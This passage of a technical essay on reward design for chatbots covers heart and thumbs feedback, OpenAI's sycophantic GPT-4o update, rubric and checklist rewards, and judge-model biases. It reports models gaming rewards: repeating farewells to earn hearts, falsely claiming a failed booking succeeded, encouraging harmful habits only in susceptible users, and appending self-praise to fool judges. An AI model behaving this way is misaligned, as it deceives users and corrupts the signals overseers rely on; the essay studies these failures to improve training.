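Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. Since such scores have no natural zero, the Bradley–Terry formula shows the size of the loss better than percentages do. If these are raw scores, a drop of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original model's reply about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%. The loss is moderate, but the gain is only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

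The farewells are the clearest case of reward hacking. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, so the model learned to say goodbye. In one conversation with the most heavily trained version, the user typed gibberish several times and the model answered each message with another farewell. In another, the model answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

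Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, because only that version repeated its farewells. But the version with a weight of 0.1 already nearly tripled its use of "bye" and halved its questions, which looks like milder reward hacking.

Farewells can't explain most of the extra hearts, however. The share of replies with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If those replies earned hearts at twice the usual rate, they would raise the total by about 2%, but Meta observed a 28% increase. The rest presumably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

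A warmer tone may also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training made wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more likely on ordinary questions, and 11 points more likely when the user stated a belief. The study trained models for warmth itself, so its figures don't carry over to Meta's models. They do suggest adding a factual test, which Meta's table of results lacks, whenever approval is part of the reward.

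### Reworking the significance test

Han and colleagues report both increases in hearts as statistically significant. Their test treats every prompt as an independent trial, with $N$ prompts for each version. Because hearts are so rare, it reduces to a comparison of counts:

$$z=\frac{\hat p_t-\hat p_c}{\sqrt{2\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}}\approx\frac{H_t-H_c}{\sqrt{H_t+H_c}}$$

Here $\hat p_t$ and $\hat p_c$ are the heart rates of the trained model and the baseline, $\hat p$ is their average, and $H_t$ and $H_c$ are the numbers of hearts. With a million prompts each, the baseline receives about 1,000 hearts, the version with a weight of 0.1 receives 1,097, and the one with a weight of 0.3 receives 1,280. The values of $z$ are $97/\sqrt{2097}=2.12$ and $280/\sqrt{2280}=5.86$. Both exceed 1.96, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

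But Meta assigned users to versions, and one user can send many prompts. A user who gives one heart is more likely than others to give another, so the heart counts vary more than the formula assumes. If $k$ is the number of hearts from a user who gives at least one, the variance grows by a factor of about $\mathbb{E}[k^2]/\mathbb{E}[k]$, and $z$ shrinks by the square root of that factor.

| Hearts from each person who gives any | Variance factor | $z$ for the 9.7% rise | $z$ for the 28% rise |
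|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 1 | 2.12 | 5.86 |
| One from nine people in ten, two from the tenth | 1.18 | 1.95 | 5.39 |
| Always two | 2 | 1.50 | 4.15 |
| Always five | 5 | 0.95 | 2.62 |

The 9.7% rise stops being significant if just one in ten people who give a heart leaves a second one. The 28% rise would stay significant until the factor reached about 9, so it is probably real. The 9.7% rise is much less certain, and it belongs to the version that Han and colleagues recommend as the better balance.

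Another problem is that the rate of hearts per reply can rise just because conversations get shorter. Suppose a conversation has five replies and ends with a heart, a rate of 20%. If the model ends the conversation one reply earlier and still gets the heart, the rate becomes 25%. The trained models tended to close conversations, so this could explain some of the increase. Dividing each group's hearts by the number of users assigned to it, and estimating the error from the spread between users, would deal with both problems.

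Counting by user doesn't remove the model's effect on what people ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users' prompts depend on the replies they got earlier, so a model can raise its score by eliciting prompts it handles well. A bubbly model might attract more companionship chat, where hearts are common, without giving anyone better replies. The same process can hide an improvement, because people may need time to discover what a new model can do.

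### Conversation length and return visits

Two projects from 2023 tried engagement signals on much weaker models. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained small reward models on logs to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, not regenerate the reply, or both. The app then generated four replies with a 6-billion-parameter chat model and used the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-4 sampling). The chat model itself was not trained on the reward.

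The next table compares each reward against using no reward model, in a 30-day test on new users. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points.

| The reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward signal that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The paper's abstract links conversations up to 70% longer with a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the reward that produced that rise was based on regeneration and lengthened conversations by only 17%. Regeneration is a sign of friction, so avoiding annoyance seems to have kept more users than prolonging the chat, even on an app made for chatting.

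Star ratings were less useful, because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Models that predicted whether it would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9 to 10%. Telling bad replies from acceptable ones evidently helped more than telling acceptable ones from excellent ones. Engagement also depends on more than the text. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by a second, conversations became 3% shorter.

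At about the same time, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) examined what else changes when a system optimises such signals. The researchers used 3.1 million replies from Meta's BlenderBot, an early public chatbot, to train classifiers that predict how the user will respond. For each test conversation, the bot wrote 20 replies and a classifier picked one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen reply with the bot's ordinary reply, and a judge model checked for faults.

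| Classifier predicts that the user will | Workers preferred new / old reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Reply at all | 32% / 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Write at least 20 words | 43% / 31% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Write something positive | 38% / 31.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Write something joyful | 36.5% / 27% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Rewarding replies for getting any answer at all made them more provocative but no better. Pang and colleagues suspect that the selected replies goaded people into answering. They also tried to predict how many turns remained, but dropped the idea because their classifiers were less than 60% accurate on balanced data. A single reply is apparently a weak predictor of how long a conversation will last.

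Rewarding joy halved controversial replies, and crowdworkers liked the result. Pang and colleagues add that avoiding controversy may also mean avoiding serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. They did not count flattery, but the closest fault they did count, insincerity, was about as common with the joy signal (22.5%) as without it (20%).

Whether a return visit should raise or lower the reward depends on the product. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day test of a customer-support model against the company's existing bot. The share of customers who contacted support again within 48 hours was 28.9% with the model and 34.1% with the bot. Experts also found errors in fewer of the model's reviewed conversations, 9.3% against 25.9%. Rewarding return visits would have ranked the better model below the bot. With a general chatbot, users may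 return after either success or failure. A tenant who got help writing a letter to a landlord may come back with a tax question because the letter worked, or may come back because the landlord ignored it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

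The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the post doesn't include the reward weights or a test of the thumbs reward alone.

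A made-up example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the total weight, the honest reply scores 0.12 higher than the flattering one. At 40%, it scores 0.06 lower. The flattering reply wins at any weight above one third, so a designer who tried only 10% and 20% would not see the order change.

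OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small live A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results instead.

The live test was unlikely to detect this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. If people like flattery, all three can rise along with the reward. A gold score has to measure something the proxy leaves out, but here both the live test and the new reward depended on whether users were pleased at the time.

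*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had also become an important measure by April 2025. According to the article, engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful for live testing. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too prone to prolong conversations and validate the user, but OpenAI released it.

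Choosing between versions in this way is best-of-$n$ sampling applied to whole models. It favours whatever brings people back, even if no training reward measures return visits. The selection pressure is weak with a handful of candidates, but it adds up if a company repeats the choice at every update. The rollback suggests that the problem was older than HH, since OpenAI returned to a version from March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

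OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had changed how it uses feedback, but gave no details. It also said that OpenAI cares less about how much time people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they do what they came to do, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

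GPT-5, which came out that month, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Such a target gives the people who choose between versions a reason to prefer the one that users come back to, though it doesn't show that return visits entered the training reward.

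### Learning which users to mislead

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for users to notice within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a case that would be harder to spot, in which only some users reward bad behaviour. Language models played the users and gave thumbs up or down. After each round, Williams and colleagues used that feedback to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

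In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and approved of replies that supported it, so the model learned to encourage the habit. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

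Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else sound advice. A hypothetical example shows why this behaviour earns more reward. Suppose encouragement raises approval from 40% to 90% among susceptible users and lowers it from 80% to 20% among the others. Encouraging everyone lowers average approval by 58 percentage points. Encouraging only the 2% raises it by one point, so anyone monitoring overall satisfaction would see a small improvement.

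The safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it stopped the lies and left the model subtly talking users out of their trips. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and never did when only 2% of users were susceptible.

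Williams and colleagues decided what the susceptible users would approve of, so their experiment shows what training on such feedback does, but not how many real people give it. Many of the user descriptions also hinted that the person was gullible, although the result held without those hints. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and a more capable one might need fewer clues to tell which users are susceptible.

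User feedback is easier to exploit selectively than annotator feedback, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on the simulation. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But conversation history and stored memories contain a good deal of information about the user.

### Whether users are worse judges than annotators

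Han and colleagues argue for user signals because annotators' preferences may differ from those of real users. User feedback also costs almost nothing to collect and comes from real use of the model. In its account of the failed update, OpenAI still called thumbs data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Annotators also reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. A designer who replaces users with annotators therefore still rewards agreement to some extent.

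*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. On one benchmark, which tests agreement with users' opinions, Olmo 3 rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

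This weakens the common claim that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, and it means that removing an approval reward won't make a flattering model honest. User signals could still contribute to sycophancy, because none of the three training recipes used thumbs or hearts from a live product. A model can also start out sycophantic and become more so, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o.

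The best evidence against rewarding approval comes from experiments on what people choose. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Approval in this experiment measured feeling understood, which a designer could easily mistake for usefulness. Nearly half the participants preferred one of the other two chatbots, so a reward based on the average choice would also serve many people badly.

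Sycophancy also increases users' trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the sycophantic model as more capable and more honest, so asking users whether they trust a model does not correct for flattery. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, describes sycophancy as a predictable result of optimising for short-term approval and warns that emotional support can turn into endorsing a user's delusions.

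Disapproval seems to be a safer signal than approval. On Chai, rewards that screened out regenerated or badly rated replies did better than the reward for top ratings, though the measures were retention and length, not quality. But people also click thumbs-down on bad news, so penalizing every thumbs-down would teach the model to avoid accurate replies that users don't want to hear. For example, if a tenant burned the carpet and the landlord may lawfully deduct the repair cost, the tenant may give a thumbs-down to a reply that says so and a heart to one that promises the whole deposit back.

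A designer can send replies that got a thumbs-down to a reviewer who can tell faulty replies from correct but unwelcome ones, and train only on the faults. If the reviewer checks 200 of these replies and finds that 50 were correct, a quarter of the penalties would have pushed the model in the wrong direction. The reviewer should also check some replies that received hearts, since users rarely complain about pleasant falsehoods.

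## Scoring qualities with another model

A training run needs scores for many thousands of replies, and a reviewer can check only a few hundred. For qualities that a program can't count, such as clarity, tone, completeness and tact, developers describe what they want and have a judge model score each reply against that description. If the description is vague, the model being trained can score well with a superficial imitation of the quality. *Behavior Rewards*, a practitioner's guide, warns that rewarding politeness produces grovelling filler and that rewarding completeness can end up rewarding length.

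### Building a rubric score

A rubric breaks the quality into criteria that a judge model can answer with yes or no. The designer gives each criterion a weight, the judge marks the reply on each one, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria that the reply meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

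The rubric below is for the tenant who wants a deposit back. Its weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which labels each criterion essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). A pitfall is a serious mistake, and a reply earns the points by avoiding it.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the tenant what to do if the landlord refuses to pay | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
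| Gives every deadline that applies | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Acknowledges that the dispute is stressful | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Makes no false claims about the law | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | 2.9 in total | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 | 0.9/2.9 = 0.31 |

The rewards rank the replies in the same order as the adviser's marks of 9, 7 and 2. But C earns almost a third of the points just because it is too short to contain a false claim. The designer can fix this by counting the last criterion only when the reply meets the first.

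Yes-or-no marks also produce ties, which give GRPO no training signal, so a useful rubric needs some criteria that the current model meets only part of the time.

The judge can mark all the criteria in one call or use a separate call for each. *Autorubric* uses separate calls so that the mark for one criterion doesn't influence the next, and it lets the judge answer that it can't assess a criterion. With 16 replies and four criteria, that takes 64 calls per prompt instead of 16. Marking all the criteria in one call costs less, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the marks then depend on the order of the criteria.

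### Rubrics written from reference answers

Few teams can afford to have experts write a rubric for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts.

In one version, a program summed the marks as above. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark did best overall, so most of the benefit seems to come from showing the judge the criteria rather than from summing the marks. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

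The main baseline was a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and reply | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
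| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each add about 8 points alone, and together they add 12. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric clearly beats the reference answer, but a lead of 0.3 points is too small to support that. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench comparison, so some of the 31% gain may come from replies that suit this judge. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement, because those questions have right answers.

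### Checklists for each prompt

A checklist is a rubric drawn from the user's own instruction. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat. For each request, small models wrote replies of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways a reply could fail and gave each a weight from 0 to 100. Asking for criteria directly produced worse checklists, which tended to repeat the instruction.

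The researchers then had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model score each item from 0 to 100, and averaged 25 scores to reduce noise. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a reply contains a certain word, a small program also gave a score. They sampled two replies per request, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO.

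In one of their examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist that asked whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

The next table compares rewards on four tests. FollowBench measures how often a reply meets every constraint, and InFoBench measures the share of requirements met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give win rates on general requests. Skywork is a reward model trained on preferences.

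| Reward | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Single mark from the same judge | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved scores on every test, including a fifth on formatting instructions. But the paper's title claims too much, since Skywork did better on both tests of general requests. Correcting for length cuts its AlpacaEval lead from 8.6 points to 4.4, so some of that lead probably came from longer replies. Checklists also helped an untuned Qwen model, though less than ordinary fine-tuning. Checklist training raised the share of the model's replies that met every FollowBench constraint from 38.8% to 51.7%, while fine-tuning on WildChat raised it to 55.8%.

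The marking took about four days on eight high-end processors. Cutting the number of marks per item from 25 to 5 more than halved the time and kept most of the benefit, though the model then did worse on the more ambiguous constraints.

### Questions that a reply should answer

Another way to judge completeness is to test what a reader could learn from the reply. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General to Targeted Rewards*, had GPT-4o-mini write 9,271 questions that need long answers, with about 15 true-or-false proxy questions for each. The model in training answers the main question, and GPT-4o-mini then tries to answer the proxy questions from that reply. The reward is the share it gets right:

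$$S=\frac{\text{proxy questions answered correctly}}{\text{proxy questions}}$$

For the deposit question, a proxy question might be "Does the landlord have to justify each deduction?" If a reader of reply A could answer 12 of 15 such questions, A would score 0.8.

A judge could reward an empty reply by always answering "true", since most of the correct answers are "true", or by answering from general knowledge. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, because Qwen2.5-7B's replies averaged only 51%. A designer can check for it by giving the judge the questions without a reply.

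After two rounds of DPO, accuracy on ProxyQA, a benchmark of the same form with human-curated questions, rose from 32.4% to 35.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 25.0% to 30.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on a judge's overall mark instead lowered accuracy to 25.7% and 23.4%. That judge gave one smaller Qwen model's replies an average of 99%, so its marks barely distinguished good replies from bad. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the new replies were clearer or more pleasant to read, and their reward favours replies that contain many facts.

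### When criteria beat a single score

In all three projects, training on criteria did better than training on one overall score from a judge model. The gains were clearest on tests that resemble the reward. HealthBench grades with rubrics, FollowBench checks constraints and ProxyQA uses prepared questions. Evidence from other kinds of test is limited to the 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond and a rise of about three points on each of the two general tests in the checklist study.

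Checklists did better than Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences, when requests contained many explicit requirements. Skywork did better on ordinary requests, where much of what makes a reply good isn't stated in the instruction. Checklists may therefore be less useful for teaching a model tact or a pleasant tone than for teaching it to follow a detailed brief.

### Testing a judge for errors

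All these rewards inherit the judge's errors. A designer can look for these errors by changing one feature of a reply that shouldn't affect its score and checking whether the judge scores it differently.

| The judge prefers | What to change | What can reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| The reply it sees first | Swap the order of the two replies | Use both orders and treat disagreement as a tie |
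| Longer replies | Reword a reply at greater length without adding information | Add a criterion against padding |
| Formatting | Add headings and bullet points to the same text | Remove formatting before judging |
| Confident wording | "The deadline is" against "I think the deadline is" | Check the claim against trusted notes |
| Its own style | Have judges from other families mark the same reply | Use a judge from another family, or several |

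*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models for position bias by showing them pairs of replies in both orders. An unbiased judge should pick the first reply half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Repeating the question with the replies in the same order doesn't reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent judges on that test because it repeated its bias.

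Rubrics don't remove position bias either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that judges prefer score options at particular places in the list. Randomly reordering the options a few times reduced the effect for most models.

**Length.** The two largest recent tests seem to disagree about whether model judges favor longer replies. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, less than 0.011 for every judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired replies with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long. The right verdict for each pair was a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

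Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both studies, with a correlation of 0.0025 in one and a strong preference for padding in the other. The edited pairs are the better guide for training because they isolate what a policy can exploit. All five judges usually preferred a complete reply to one that broke off early, so the pairs don't show that length should never count.

Formatting caused the largest error in Soumik's tests. With identical content, the bias towards formatted text was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, whereas four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Some preference for formatting might be justified, because it can make text easier to read. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so a designer using a newer one should repeat the test.

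**Confident wording.** There is less evidence on this cue, but related cues clearly affect judges. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested the effect of adding remarks about authority and popular opinion to otherwise identical answers. The judge's scores fell by 0.79 and 1.56 points respectively, while human ratings of quality moved by less than 0.3. A test of confidence itself should include claims that are wrong or uncertain, because rewarding "The deadline is 14 days" is a mistake only when the deadline is different or doubtful.

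Raw scores are a misleading measure of whether a judge favors its own replies, because a strong model may rate its own replies highly and be right. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own replies an average of 5.78 and others' 4.92. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 4.01 and 3.50, while Grok 4.3 scored its own replies lower, at 3.68 against 4.35. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences.

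*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for medical answers. For each answer, it compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the ranks given by outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answers too favourably, including judges whose answers rarely came first, and judges favoured other models from their family by about as much. Removing the rubric didn't weaken this bias, and hiding which model wrote an answer barely changed it.

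The two studies use different tasks and controls, so the size of the bias remains unsettled. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that measures how much more often a judge picks its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Until this is settled, a designer has reason to avoid training a model with a judge from its own family, as the checklist study did.

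Several precautions work better together. Soumik asked judges to score explicit criteria and reason step by step, and swapped the order of the replies. Together, these steps raised agreement with human choices over a plain prompt by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Learning to exploit the judge

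An error that affects one score in ten may barely matter in an evaluation, but training pushes the model towards replies that exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding faults to a judge. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the fault in six of eight experiments.

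The self-praise bonus did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. A model trained on instruction-following with the same bonus fell from 33.3 to 23.7 on a test of that skill, but did slightly better on Arena-Hard (10.5 compared with 8.5). A judge model also grades Arena-Hard, and it may also score self-praise too highly.

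The model began exploiting a feature sooner when that feature already tended to accompany good replies. In the instruction-following runs, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful replies, and the model was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful replies, and the model began exploiting it only at step 478. A short trial is therefore likely to miss exploits that rely on features associated with bad replies.

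Ordinary judges have enough faults of their own for this to happen. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and counted how many all three rejected.

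| Judge used in training | Rejected, medical | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no rise | 19–28%, no rise |

By the end of training, most of what the model had learned from GPT-4o-mini was how to get credit for criteria it hadn't met. The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. On the deposit rubric, for example, it might accept one deadline when the criterion asks for all of them, infer a step that the reply never states, or accept a general mention of courts instead of an explanation of how to make a claim. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

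A policy's replies can also include text aimed at the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which models added long evaluations of their own replies to fool the judge. In the deposit example, such a reply might end with "This answer covers every deadline that applies" without naming any deadlines.

### Satisfying the rubric with a worse reply

Even a perfect judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel using the rubric preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's reply on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

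Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics is the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded replies for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but covering every way it could mislead or bore the reader is nearly impossible. As training went on, replies grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is only a correlation, and the panel's overall preference is only a judgement by models.

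The deposit rubric has the same gap. If the policy adds a sentence of sympathy and five paragraphs on the history of tenancy law to reply A, the new reply meets all four criteria. It scores 1.0 against A's 0.90, although the tenant now has to search for the useful part.

Gunjal and colleagues found that a single overall score made a poor reward, yet here an overall judgement caught what the rubric missed. These findings are compatible because a judge's overall impression can be useful for checking replies from a model trained on a different reward, even if a model trained to maximize that impression would soon exploit it.

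### Repairs

**Negative criteria.** The simplest repair is to add a criterion that penalises the fault. Viswanathan et al. found early on that their model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the reply address the request directly without irrelevant material. In the deposit rubric, a similar criterion with a weight of 1.0 would lower the padded reply's score to 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, and raise A's to 3.6/3.9, or 0.92. He et al. proposed criteria against self-evaluation for the same reason. This works only for faults the designer has already seen or imagined.

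**Revised rubrics.** A designer can also add criteria as new faults appear. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a method that compares pairs of replies during training to find criteria the original rubric lacks, but they didn't test it themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead checks the rubric for defects and repairs them before training starts. The two approaches complement each other, since a policy may learn exploits during training that no earlier check could catch. Rewards from before and after a change in criteria aren't comparable, so the designer should track progress with a separate, fixed test.

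**Random omission.** *Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric fixed but ignores a random 30 to 50% of its criteria at each step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. All replies to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise a reply could win by being scored on easier ones. Similar criteria need to be omitted together. If two criteria reward tidy structure and each is independently omitted 50% of the time, at least one remains 75% of the time, and tidy structure still raises the score.

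Dropout raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average gold score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical ones. It slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The runs without dropout had peaked at 67.5 and 31.2, so stopping them at their peaks would have done better than continuing with dropout. The reverse approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

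Mahmoud and colleagues more than halved the loss of overall quality by replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The main obstacle to using better judges, or several of them, is price. *Rubric Dropout* used its gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for periodic checks because it costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

Several cheaper judges can vote instead. If each wrongly accepts 10% of the criteria that a reply fails, and their errors are independent, a majority of three will wrongly accept only 2.8%. But the errors are probably not independent, because the weak and strong judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments made the same kinds of mistake. A designer can measure the overlap by having an expert mark a few hundred criteria and counting how often the judges wrongly accept the same one. If all three always make the same errors, voting costs three times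 as much as using one judge and leaves the error rate at 10%.

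## Combining several signals into one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each reply, so a designer who measures quality, novelty and cost must choose a rule for combining them. The table shows new invented scores from 0 to 1 for the three deposit replies, and the results of combining them under three rules. The quality score comes from a judge model that rates C more favorably than the adviser did.

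| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Novelty | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | |
| Cost | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
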